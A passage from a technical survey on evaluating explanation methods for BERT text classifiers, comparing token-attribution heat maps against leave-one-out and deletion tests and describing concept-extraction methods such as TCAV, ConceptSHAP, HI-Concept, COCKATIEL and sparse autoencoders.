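| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| **IMDB** | | | | |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | −0.94 | 2.20 | 3.14 |
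| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 2.70 | 1.98 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.04 | 1.38 | 2.85 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | −2.64 | 3.72 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.26 | −3.02 | 3.73 | 6.75 |

On SST, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP, which also passes relevance through the softmax. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. On IMDB the difference almost disappears, and they suggest this may be because longer texts contain more correlated features. On both datasets, agreement for rollout and integrated gradients is close to zero, as it would be for random scores, although rollout's deletion gap is clearly positive.

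AttnLRP has a larger deletion gap than leave-one-out on SST, and both LRP methods have more than twice the leave-one-out gap on IMDB. This is possible because each leave-one-out score measures the effect of removing one token from an otherwise complete text. In the four-word review, removing "moving" lowers the classifier's output by 0.4 at first but by 1.8 once "superb" is gone. A map that gives both words high scores can therefore do better than leave-one-out over several deletions. The IMDB deletions were also coarser, because You and colleagues removed blocks of 16 neighbouring tokens to save time but computed leave-one-out scores for single tokens.

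**Where the softmax rule does harm.** They then switched off the softmax rule in some layers of AttnLRP and kept it in the others. A selection of the results:

| Softmax rule switched off in | SST correlation | SST gap | IMDB correlation | IMDB gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Layers 1–6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
| Layers 7–12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
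| Layers 11–12 | 0.26 | 0.86 | 0.20 | 6.67 |
| Layers 2–12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All layers (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, the correlation improves mainly when the rule is switched off in the later layers. Switching it off in the tenth layer alone raises the correlation to 0.32, the largest effect of any single layer. You and colleagues report that the largest gains in both the correlation and the deletion gap come from several middle and later layers. Their IMDB correlations only partly fit this. On IMDB, switching the rule off in the last two layers improves the deletion gap but lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20. The highest correlation, 0.30, comes from switching it off in the first seven to nine layers.

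The table's gaps of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.78 for AttnLRP, CP-LRP and leave-one-out are too close to rank, because treating the first layer like the other eleven is enough to change the SST gap from 0.98 to 0.79.

The second problem that You and colleagues identify is that AttnLRP's scores for a product can depend on how the network groups the factors, because its rule gives each of two factors half the relevance. Let $y=x_1x_2x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, so that $y=24$. A network that computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives 12 to the bracket and 12 to $x_3$, then splits the bracket's 12 equally, so the inputs score 6, 6 and 12. A network that computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Both networks compute the same function, and the leave-one-out score is 24 for every input in both, since setting any factor to zero makes the product zero.

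They checked that this also happens in trained networks by building two small attention models without a softmax, which shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication. On handwritten digits, AttnLRP's scores for the two models had a correlation of 0.79 with each other, but only about 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients is designed to give equivalent networks identical scores, and it did so here, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out. A method can therefore be consistent between equivalent networks and still disagree with leave-one-out. BERT has a softmax between the two multiplications, so they cannot be regrouped in exactly this way, and the example counts against the rule in general more than against any particular BERT map.

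### Contrast-CAT

Han, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Contrast-CAT*, compared a new method with eleven others on BERT-base. It starts from the hidden state $A_i^l$ of token $i$ in layer $l$ and subtracts the hidden state $R_i^l$ at the same position in a reference text to which the classifier gives a probability below 0.001 for the class. With $f_c$ as the class score and $\hat\alpha_i^l$ as the average attention to the token, the score is

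$$I_i=\sum_{l}\hat\alpha_i^l\sum_j\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A_{ij}^l}\,\big(A_{ij}^l-R_{ij}^l\big)$$

The subtraction should remove whatever the text shares with texts of other classes. The method computes such a map for each of 30 references and tests each map by deleting its top tokens. It then keeps the maps whose average drop is at least one standard deviation above the mean and averages them.

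Han and colleagues deleted 10% to 90% of the tokens and measured the average drop in the predicted probability. A large drop indicates good token scores when they deleted the most relevant tokens first, and poor scores when they deleted the least relevant first. The gaps in the table are the differences between their results for the two deletion orders.

| Method | SST-2, most first | SST-2, least first | SST-2 gap | IMDB, most first | IMDB, least first | IMDB gap |
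|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.386 | 0.249 | 0.137 | 0.335 | 0.158 | 0.177 |
| Rollout | 0.329 | 0.373 | −0.044 | 0.339 | 0.126 | 0.213 |
| Transformer attribution | 0.432 | 0.215 | 0.217 | 0.458 | 0.061 | 0.397 |
| AttCAT | 0.461 | 0.205 | 0.256 | 0.644 | 0.119 | 0.525 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.109 | 0.681 | −0.572 | 0.075 | 0.709 | −0.634 |
| Contrast-CAT | 0.654 | 0.147 | 0.507 | 0.738 | 0.047 | 0.691 |

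AttCAT multiplies hidden states by their gradients and by attention, without using a reference input. In the AttCAT paper's deletion tests on text, transformer attribution clearly beats rollout. The 2021 paper lacked this evidence. On SST-2, rollout does slightly worse than a random order would on average. A study by You and colleagues found a positive gap for rollout on the same kind of sentences, but it used a different fine-tuned BERT, removed tokens differently and measured logits instead of probabilities.

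Contrast-CAT's lead is less impressive than it looks because its final step keeps only maps that do well in a deletion test, and the evaluation is another deletion test on the same texts. No other method in the comparison selected from 30 maps in this way. With randomly chosen references in place of the full selection procedure, the SST-2 drop from deleting the most relevant tokens first is 0.433, below AttCAT's 0.461.

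The other reason is the row for attention multiplied by its gradient, which has the worst results in the table. Reversing the signs of a map swaps its two deletion orders, and so swaps its results in the two columns. With reversed signs, this simple baseline would get 0.681 and 0.109 on SST-2, better than Contrast-CAT in both columns, and 0.709 and 0.075 on IMDB, nearly as good as Contrast-CAT. Token scores that perform this far below chance contain a lot of information about the classifier. The most likely cause is a sign error in the baseline, for example from using the gradient of a training loss, which falls when the class score rises.

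Han and colleagues also measured whether maps are class-specific, using the Kendall correlation between the token rankings for two classes. Rollout and last-layer attention scored 1.00 on all four datasets because their maps don't depend on the class. Plain LRP scored between 0.53 and 0.73, transformer attribution between 0.06 and 0.34, and Contrast-CAT and AttCAT below 0.05. All four datasets have only two labels, so a signed method should score close to −1, since evidence for one label is evidence against the other. A cutoff of 0.05 doesn't distinguish such a method from one whose two maps are unrelated.

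### Agreement with people

Several recent comparisons test whether the highlighted words match human judgement. In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) keeps BERT fixed and trains a small network called ExpNet to predict which words people would mark. For each token, ExpNet receives the attention from [CLS] to the token and from the token to [CLS] in each of the twelve heads of BERT's last layer, giving 24 numbers. One hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a score between 0 and 1.

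The three tasks were sentiment (SST-2), grammatical acceptability (CoLA) and hate speech (HateXplain). Mihaila always trained ExpNet on two tasks and tested it on the third. Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the training words for SST-2 and CoLA, and people marked the test words for all three. The table shows token F1 for ExpNet, a random baseline and six of the twelve established methods in the comparison.

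| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.287 | 0.342 | 0.345 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| LRP | 0.339 | 0.355 | 0.372 |
| Simplified transformer attribution | 0.350 | 0.354 | 0.391 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.234 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

ExpNet scores highest on every task, but on CoLA the random baseline outscores all twelve established methods. Those twelve methods each marked a fixed number of tokens: 3 on SST-2, 9 on HateXplain and 15 on CoLA. Most CoLA sentences are short, so 15 tokens probably cover nearly the whole sentence, which would explain why all twelve scores lie between 0.323 and 0.356. The number of tokens ExpNet marked could vary. On CoLA, ExpNet scores 0.081 above the random baseline, with a confidence interval of ±0.079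 on its own score.

The ranking changes under AUROC, which is computed without a cutoff. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen marked token scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance level. ExpNet has the highest AUROC only on SST-2, and some gradient-based methods do slightly better on the other two tasks.

Mihaila argues that agreement with human marks is a more principled standard than removal tests when people have to rely on the explanation. But ExpNet is trained to predict what people would highlight, and its inputs include neither the logit nor the predicted label. If a classifier labelled reviews by the word "but", a scorer trained this way would still be rewarded for highlighting "superb". Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human marks as evidence of faithfulness applies fully to ExpNet. Annotators also disagree with one another. On a scale where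 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.84 on SST-2 but only 0.46 on HateXplain.

*A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured plausibility and a form of faithfulness on the same models. These were BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes, fine-tuned to detect biased sentences in news articles. Experts had marked the biased words, on average 1.7 per biased sentence. After ordinary fine-tuning, AUROC against these marks was 0.47 to 0.55 for last-layer attention, 0.43 to 0.52 for rollout and 0.58 to 0.69 for attention multiplied by its gradient. The rollout figures may be too low, because the paper's formula multiplies the layers in the reverse of the usual order.

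To make attention more plausible, they also trained versions of the models to match their [CLS] attention to the experts' words. On test sentences, this raised the AUROC of last-layer attention for both RoBERTa models but lowered it for both BERT models.

To measure faithfulness, Chen and colleagues masked the experts' words, then restored the original activations of up to 30 attention heads and measured how much of the model's ability to separate biased from unbiased sentences returned. Across the eight models, this recovery had no consistent relationship with plausibility. The comparison is only indirect evidence about heat maps, because recovery shows how concentrated the computation is in a few heads, and a model with a widely spread computation could still have a faithful map of its input words.

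### When a good-looking map fails the removal test

In *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, Kancharla (2026) compared integrated gradients, rollout and SHAP on a DistilBERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 and judged integrated gradients the best. Integrated gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging" and gave similar maps for similar sentences. Rollout often emphasised [CLS], punctuation and function words, and SHAP was noisy. In the SST experiment on BERT, however, integrated gradients scores were almost uncorrelated with leave-one-out scores (−0.05).

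The two findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Kancharla lists faithfulness as a criterion but defines it by whether the highlighted words "plausibly influence" the prediction. He judged this by looking at the maps and did not remove any words to see whether the prediction changed. A person can see from a map that "wonderful" is a sensible reason for a positive label, but not whether DistilBERT used it.

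Redundant words can also make the two results disagree, even if a map is correct by its own definition. Suppose a classifier scores "a wonderful, engaging film" by adding 1 if at least one of the two adjectives is present and 0.1 if "film" is present. Integrated gradients, with an empty text as its baseline, gives 0.5 to each adjective, 0.1 to "film" and 0 to "a". The leave-one-out scores are 0.1 for "film" and 0 for both adjectives, since either one is enough. The correlation is −0.44, although the map highlights the words that a reader would want to see.

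Redundancy can't be the whole explanation. In this example the map would still do well on deletion, because removing both adjectives makes the output collapse. But in the experiments of You and colleagues, integrated gradients had a deletion gap of only 0.12 on SST and −0.72 on IMDB, where its order was worse than a random one would be on average. Either its scores were poor for those classifiers or something in the set-up, such as the baseline or the scaling, lowered its results. You and colleagues normalise every map to sum to 1 before computing correlations. If they divide by the signed sum, any map with a negative total has all its signs reversed. Rollout scores are never negative, so they would not be affected.

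Integrated gradients may therefore work on text in some cases, but sensible-looking maps don't justify recommending it for debugging. For sentences as short as those in SST-2, a leave-one-out test takes a few dozen forward passes per sentence, so there's little reason to rely on appearance.

### Objections to the tests

**Texts with missing words are unlike the training data.** A classifier fine-tuned on complete reviews may respond to a review with words removed in ways that have little to do with those words. You et al. list this as a limitation of their own reference scores. The problem is worse for sufficiency, which removes everything except the highlighted tokens. If a map highlights 10% of a 300-token review, the classifier gets 30 tokens without their context. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) raises the same concern about both removing and masking words.

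Replacing tokens instead of deleting them keeps the text the same length, but the choice of replacement can affect the results. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues, with theory and examples, that the ranking of attribution methods in deletion tests is highly sensitive to what replaces the removed features. A ranking that holds for only one kind of replacement is weak evidence of which method is better.

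**Redundant words lower each other's leave-one-out scores.** In the four-word review, "superb" and "moving" have leave-one-out scores of 0.6 and 0.4, but removing both lowers the classifier's output by 2.4. If a long review praises a film ten times, no single word matters much, and the leave-one-out scores are largely small, accidental effects. Mihaila adds that the network itself is also redundant, since other pathways can compensate for the loss of an important token. Deletion curves handle redundancy better because they remove words together, but only if the map ranks the redundant words near each other.

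The tests rank methods differently. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that this can happen even for a simple function whose output never falls when a feature is added. Their example has four features and an output of 20 when all are present. Removing one feature lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. They compare three sets of scores on three tests. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use the top two features, while infidelity is the average squared difference between a feature's score and the drop in output from removing it.

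| Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each set of scores ranks first on one test. The first set is identical to the leave-one-out scores but ranks last on both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Features 3 and 4 look unimportant when removed one at a time, but removing both lowers the output by 19, because features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing without them.

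Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the term "faithfulness" does not specify which comparisons count, and that the purpose of an explanation has to determine them. That seems right for a heat map. Someone who wants to know which single word to change to alter the prediction needs leave-one-out scores. Sufficiency is the relevant test for a short excerpt meant to stand in for the whole review, and comprehensiveness is the relevant test for whether the highlights leave out important evidence.

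**Maps that keep more tokens have an advantage in some tests.** These tests keep each token with a probability that depends on its score, so more of the text remains when a map has many high scores. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) found that, on IMDB with a Llama model, an average of 80 tokens remained with random scores and about 20 with sparse gradient-based maps. When the amount of retained text was equal, the attribution methods beat random scores only if more than half of the text remained.

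**A biased method can pass the tests.** Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, fine-tuned BERT and its successor ModernBERT on sequences of 20 tokens with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. The top-scoring token in a map should therefore be equally likely to appear at any position. With plain gradients, it appeared at certain positions much more often than at others. For BERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the distance from an even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.53 with plain gradients and 0.11 with integrated gradients.

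Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did not reveal this bias. On sequences of unique punctuation marks, they stayed between −0.07 and 0.01 for all six methods. In one sense that is correct, since no token influenced these classifiers much. But it means that removal tests are informative only for a classifier that has learned its task, and that a near-zero result may reflect the classifier rather than the map. Kamp and colleagues suggest using the two measures to check the model in such cases.

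### A small test protocol

The following protocol is enough for one classifier and a few scoring methods.

1. **Fix the output and the texts.** Use the logit of the predicted class and a few hundred texts that played no part in developing the scoring method. Confirm that the classifier does much better than chance on them.
2. **Choose two ways of removing a token,** for example blocking attention to it and replacing it with BERT's mask token. Never remove [CLS] or [SEP].
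3. **Compute leave-one-out scores** and correlate them with each map. For methods without negative scores, also use absolute values. Don't divide signed scores by their sum.
4. **Delete tokens in both orders,** removing 10%, 20% and 50% of each text, and record the gap between the two averages. At the same percentages, compute comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so that every method removes the same number of tokens.
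5. **Run the random control.** Shuffle each map's scores among the tokens of the same text, about 20 times, and repeat steps 3 and 4. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the scores and destroys only their connection to the words.
6. **Compare text by text.** Subtract the control's result from the map's result for each text, and resample the texts to get a confidence interval for the average difference. A method passes if the interval excludes zero with both ways of removing tokens.
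7. **Report plausibility separately.** If people have marked the texts, compute token F1 and compare it with its own random control.

The control is necessary because chance is not zero for every test. Removing random words also lowers the probability of a label, so random scores have positive comprehensiveness. For token F1, if a map highlights $k$ of $n$ tokens and people marked $m$, random highlighting gets on average

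$$\mathbb{E}[F_1]=\frac{2km}{n(k+m)}$$

With three highlighted and three marked words, the F1 expected by chance is 0.15 in a sentence of 20 tokens and 0.3 in one of 10. An F1 of 0.3 would therefore be twice the chance level for the longer sentence but no better than chance for the shorter one.

If a method's gap is far below the control's, its scores may be informative but have the wrong sign, as with the attention-times-gradient baseline in the Contrast-CAT comparison. Before the method is ruled out, it is worth reversing the scores and repeating the test on new texts, which will show whether the sign was wrong.

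## Extracting concepts from hidden states

Even a heat map that passes the removal tests shows only which words influenced the label. In the review "The acting was superb, but the plot dragged", a high score for "dragged" could mean that the classifier responded to a complaint about pace, a complaint about the plot or just a negative word. Concept extraction looks for patterns that recur in the hidden states of many texts. Each pattern may match a concept, such as complaints about pace.

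### Choices before the search

The researcher first picks a layer. In BERT's last layer, only the [CLS] state reaches the classification head, so each text gives one vector, and a concept describes the text as a whole, such as a sports report. In earlier layers, every token's state can still affect the prediction. If the search uses all these states, concepts describe words in context, such as negative adjectives. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) start at the layer closest to the prediction and move to earlier layers until the user is satisfied.

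Concepts can be named in advance or discovered. Named concepts have a clear meaning, but someone has to collect examples of each, and the classifier may rely on a concept that nobody thought to test. Discovered concepts avoid this problem, but people have to name them afterwards. *COCKATIEL* (Jourdan, Picard and colleagues, 2023) points out that the names depend on who chooses them. The researcher also has to decide how many concepts to look for, and published choices for text classifiers range from 3 to 600.

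### Concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, test named concepts. Their method, TCAV, has five steps:

1. Collect examples of the concept, such as sentences about acting, and random examples for comparison.
2. Record the hidden states of both groups in one layer and train a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell them apart.
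3. Take the unit vector $v$ that is perpendicular to the probe's boundary and points towards the concept's examples. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each text $x$ of class $k$, with hidden state $h$, compute how fast the logit $f_k$ changes along that vector:

$$S_k(x)=\nabla f_k(h)\cdot v$$

5. Report the share of the class's texts for which $S_k(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.

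Suppose each hidden state has two entries, the gradient of the "positive" logit for one review is (1.5, −0.5), and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). Then $S=0.9-0.4=0.5$, so a small step towards "acting" raises the logit. If $S$ is positive for 80 of 100 positive reviews, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score depends only on the sign of $S$, so 80 tiny positive values give the same score as 80 large ones.

A probe trained on two random groups of examples also yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random examples, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In an image classifier, this test removed a spurious link between dots and zebras.

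The test can't guarantee that the vector represents the concept it is named after, because a probe uses whatever distinguishes the two groups. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector trained on pictures of chief executives, pinstripes ranked highest. Similarly, if most example sentences about acting are favourable, the vector will partly represent praise. Training the probe to distinguish the concept from a related one, such as acting from plot, can reduce this problem because the vector then depends less on what both groups share.

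TCAV is a poor fit for BERT's final [CLS] state. If the classification head is linear, the gradient of a logit is a row of the head's weight matrix, which is the same for every text. $S$ is therefore the same for every text too, so the score can only be 0 or 1, no matter how weak the effect is.

Eggen and colleagues train the probe on the states of all tokens instead. They compute $S$ separately for each token and weight it by the attention from [CLS] to that token. In the early layers of their model, a few tokens had much higher concept sensitivity than the rest, but in deeper layers the sensitivity was spread more evenly. They suggest that self-attention passes information about the concept between tokens. Their model was an image transformer, so this remains to be tested on BERT.

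### Concepts that rebuild the prediction

Ten concepts can all have high TCAV scores and still leave most of a classifier's predictions unexplained. Yeh and colleagues therefore look for a set of concepts from which the predictions can be rebuilt. Each concept is a unit vector $c_j$, and its score is

$$p_j(x)=\text{TH}(h\cdot c_j,\beta)$$

where $h$ is scaled to length 1 and TH sets values below the threshold $\beta$ to zero. A small network $g$ turns the concept scores into a rebuilt hidden state $\hat h=g(p(x))$. The remaining part of the original classifier, $\psi$, then predicts a label from $\hat h$. The completeness of the set is

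$$\eta=\frac{\text{accuracy from concept scores}-\text{chance accuracy}}{\text{accuracy of the classifier}-\text{chance accuracy}}$$

On IMDB reviews, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97 for a convolutional network (which processes short stretches of text) that was 90% accurate. Chance is 50%, so the predictions rebuilt from the concepts were about 89% accurate. Completeness compares predictions with the true labels rather than with the classifier's output, so even a completeness of 1 doesn't guarantee that the concepts reproduce individual predictions. Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on up to 20% of reviews.

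Training adjusts the concept vectors and $g$ to maximise the probability of the correct label. Two further terms in the objective favour concepts that are close to actual pieces of text and far from each other.

ConceptSHAP, the name of the importance score and often of the whole method, divides $\eta$ among the concepts by their Shapley values. Suppose a classifier outputs "positive" if exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present in half of the texts, independently of the other. Either concept alone allows only chance accuracy, so its completeness is 0, while both together have a completeness of 1. The first concept's share is

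$$s_1=\tfrac12\big(\eta(\{1\})-\eta(\varnothing)\big)+\tfrac12\big(\eta(\{1,2\})-\eta(\{2\})\big)=\tfrac12$$

and the second gets the same. TCAV would miss both. Strengthening one concept raises the output if the other is absent and lowers it if the other is present, so the TCAV score is 0.5, as it would be for an unrelated concept.

The four IMDB concepts had ConceptSHAP values of 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141. These sum to 0.90, although Shapley values should sum to the total of 0.97. The first concept's most frequent words included "worst" and "awful", the second's "not" and "even", and the fourth's "excellent" and "perfectly". The third was mildly positive and mostly about plots.

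To check the concepts, Yeh and colleagues added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of every test review. The average prediction score changed from 0.516 to 0.103, 0.364, 0.594 and 0.678 for concepts 1 to 4, respectively. The first concept changed predictions more than the second, despite its lower ConceptSHAP value. Yeh and colleagues suggest that the second is more useful for detecting mildly negative reviews, which would raise its contribution to completeness.

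### HI-Concept and its four losses

Zhao and colleagues argue that concepts can rebuild a prediction without having caused it. They compare this to ice cream sales and sunburn, which rise together in hot weather although neither causes the other. Their method, HI-Concept, keeps ConceptSHAP's concept vectors, threshold and rebuilding network and applies them to BERT's final [CLS] state. It minimises the sum of four losses:

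$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}+\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}+\lambda_e\mathcal L_{\text{enc}}+\lambda_c\mathcal L_{\text{cau}}$$

**Prediction loss.** For the label probabilities $\psi(h)_b$, this is the cross-entropy between the original and the rebuilt prediction:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=-\sum_b\psi(h)_b\log\psi(\hat h)_b$$

It prevents the concepts from explaining a different classifier, one whose predictions don't match BERT's.

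**Regularisation loss.** With $n$ concepts, and $R_j$ as the $N$ training examples closest to concept $j$,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{reg}}=-\lambda_1\frac{\sum_j\sum_{x\in R_j}c_j\cdot h(x)}{nN}+\lambda_2\frac{\sum_{j\neq k}c_j\cdot c_k}{n(n-1)}$$

The first term prevents concepts that resemble no actual text, and the second prevents near-duplicates. ConceptSHAP uses the same two terms.

**Auto-encoding loss.** This is the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt state, which has $d$ entries:

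$$\mathcal L_{\text{enc}}=\frac1d\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2$$

Without it, $\hat h$ could produce the right label while looking nothing like a real hidden state. If a linear head maps 768 entries to four logits, there are at least 764 independent directions in which the state can change without affecting the logits.

**Causality loss.** Let $\hat h_{\setminus j}$ be the state rebuilt after setting the score of concept $j$ to zero. For a selected set $\mathcal S$ of concepts,

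$$\mathcal L_{\text{cau}}=-\sum_{j\in\mathcal S}\sum_x\big|\psi(\hat h)-\psi(\hat h_{\setminus j})\big|$$

This loss is lower when removing a concept changes the prediction more, so it discourages concepts that occur with a label but have little effect on the prediction. Because it conflicts with rebuilding the hidden states accurately, Zhao and colleagues add it only halfway through the 100 training epochs and then adjust only the concept vectors. They also exempt one concept, which can hold context needed to rebuild the state.

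They measure success by average impact, which is how much the predicted probabilities change when they remove one concept, averaged over test texts and concepts. They also report the share of BERT's predictions that the rebuilt state recovers. The table shows their results for BERT with ten concepts. K-means groups the states into clusters, PCA finds the directions in which they vary most, and β-TCVAE is a neural network that learns to separate independent factors.

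| Method | AG News, impact | AG News, recovered | IMDB, impact | IMDB, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.001 | 99.79% | 0.002 | 96.68% |
| K-means | 0.028 | 86.83% | 0.038 | 98.69% |
| β-TCVAE | 0.044 | 92.30% | 0.057 | 93.86% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.025 | 93.46% | 0.050 | 95.84% |
| HI-Concept | 0.058 | 99.90% | 0.104 | 94.53% |

On AG News, HI-Concept has more than twice the impact of ConceptSHAP and recovers more predictions. On IMDB, it has about twice the impact but recovers slightly fewer predictions. The PCA results show that good recovery doesn't require any single concept to have much influence.

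The words associated with the AG News concepts also differ. One ConceptSHAP concept mixes "soccer" and "nhl" with "one", "two" and "tuesday", while a HI-Concept concept has "NBA", "football", "Yankees" and "league".

Zhao and colleagues also trained versions without one of the losses. The accuracy change measures how much the share of recovered predictions changes, on average, when one concept is removed.

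| Loss left out | Impact | Accuracy change | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.035 | 17.41% | 68.00% |
| Regularisation | 0.041 | 6.23% | 95.76% |
| Auto-encoding | 0.028 | 6.11% | 93.46% |
| Causality | 0.029 | 2.95% | 99.92% |
| None (full method) | 0.058 | 10.54% | 99.90% |

The table's results are almost certainly for AG News, although its caption in the paper gives the dataset as IMDB. The text gives AG News, and the last row exactly matches the main results for that dataset. Removing a concept affects accuracy most when the prediction loss is left out, but the rebuilt classifier then disagrees with BERT on about a third of the texts before any concept is removed. Leaving out either the causality loss or the auto-encoding loss halves the effect of removing a concept.

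The lead in impact is weaker evidence than it looks, because HI-Concept is trained to increase impact. Its causality loss is the impact with its sign reversed, and none of the other methods has such a term. Testing on new texts shows that the effect generalises, but not that BERT itself relies on these concepts. The concept is removed in a state that $g$ rebuilds, so a concept vector can also gain impact by moving to where $g$ reacts strongly. It can also gain impact by moving close to the direction of a class. For example, removing a "sports" concept will change many sports predictions, but the concept explains little beyond the label.

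### Factorising the hidden states

Jourdan and colleagues discover concepts separately for each class. Their method, COCKATIEL, takes excerpts from texts that the classifier assigns to the class and stacks their hidden states as the rows of a matrix $A$. The excerpts can be full texts, clauses or sentences of at least six words, since one or two words are usually too vague to express a concept. Non-negative matrix factorisation then approximates $A$ by a product of two smaller matrices:

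$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\;\tfrac12\lVert A-UW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Each column of $W$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ contains the concept scores of one excerpt. For example, if the concepts are (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), an excerpt with the state (2, 2, 2) has a score of 1 for each. Because no entry is negative, the method can build a state only by adding concepts, so one concept never has to cancel part of another.

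The hidden states must also be non-negative, which rules out BERT's ordinary [CLS] state. Jourdan and colleagues used RoBERTa and added a ReLU after the first layer of its classification head. COCKATIEL therefore explains a slightly modified classifier, which matters when explaining a model already in use.

To rank the concepts, they multiply the concept scores by random masks $M$ and pass the resulting states through the rest of the classifier, which gives an output $Y$. The total Sobol index of concept $i$ is the share of the variance of $Y$ that remains, on average, when all masks except $M_i$ are fixed:

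$$S_{T_i}=\frac{\mathbb E_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\text{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\text{Var}(Y)}$$

where $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the other masks. If the masks vary evenly between 0 and 1 and $Y=2M_1+M_2$, the indices are 0.8 and 0.2. If $Y=M_1M_2$, both are 4/7, or about 0.57. They add up to more than 1 because each index includes the whole interaction, which Shapley values would divide between the two concepts. Sobol indices also have no sign, so a concept that lowers the class score can rank as high as one that raises it.

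On IMDB, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices reduced the class score faster than removing them in random order.

### Clustering words in context

A word can express several concepts. Yu and colleagues give the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. Their method, LACOAT, first clusters the hidden states of words from the training texts and treats each cluster as a concept. This way, different uses of a word can end up in different clusters.

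They omit words that occur fewer than five times and randomly choose 20 occurrences of each remaining word, but they keep every [CLS] state. Each state starts as its own cluster. The algorithm repeatedly merges the two clusters $A$ and $B$ whose merger least increases the total squared distance between states and their cluster's mean. This increase, known as Ward's criterion, is

$$\Delta(A,B)=\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\lVert\mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

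where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the cluster means. If the means are 2 apart, merging two single states costs 2, while merging two clusters of ten costs 20. The algorithm therefore tends to keep large, well-separated groups apart. It stops at 400 clusters for sentiment and 600 for toxic comments.

Because a cluster has no direction by itself, Yu and colleagues remove a cluster from a prediction by averaging its states and subtracting the average from the [CLS] state. The clustering becomes too computationally demanding for very large collections of text, but with fewer than 1,000 examples the clusters are sparse and incoherent.

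### A sparse autoencoder with a classifier

Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, use a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds a hidden state from a long list of numbers that are nearly all zero:

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}})\qquad\hat h=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

For BERT-base, $z$ has 1,536 entries, twice as many as the hidden state, and TopK keeps only the ten largest. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a direction, and the matching entry of $z$ is its concept score.

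An ordinary sparse autoencoder learns whatever helps rebuild the state, including information irrelevant to the label. ClassifSAE, the method by Le Bail and colleagues, therefore trains a linear classifier jointly with the autoencoder to reproduce BERT's predicted labels from only 20 of the entries. This pushes the information relevant to the label into these 20 entries, which become the concepts, while the other entries help rebuild the state.

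Le Bail and colleagues also found that some entries were active for a large part of the dataset and strongly correlated with each other. To discourage this, they add a penalty:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sparse}}=\sum_j\sum_{i\notin\mathcal I_j}|z_i^j|$$

where $z_i^j$ is the score of concept $j$ for text $i$, and $\mathcal I_j$ is the tenth of the batch with the highest scores for that concept. In a batch of 500 texts, a concept can be active in 50 without any penalty.

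The method needs only the hidden states and BERT's labels, while ConceptSHAP and HI-Concept have to run the rest of the classifier during training. For BERT on AG News, the method took 2 minutes 34 seconds to train, compared with 9 minutes 10 seconds for ConceptSHAP and 10 minutes 56 seconds for HI-Concept.

### Influence against coherence

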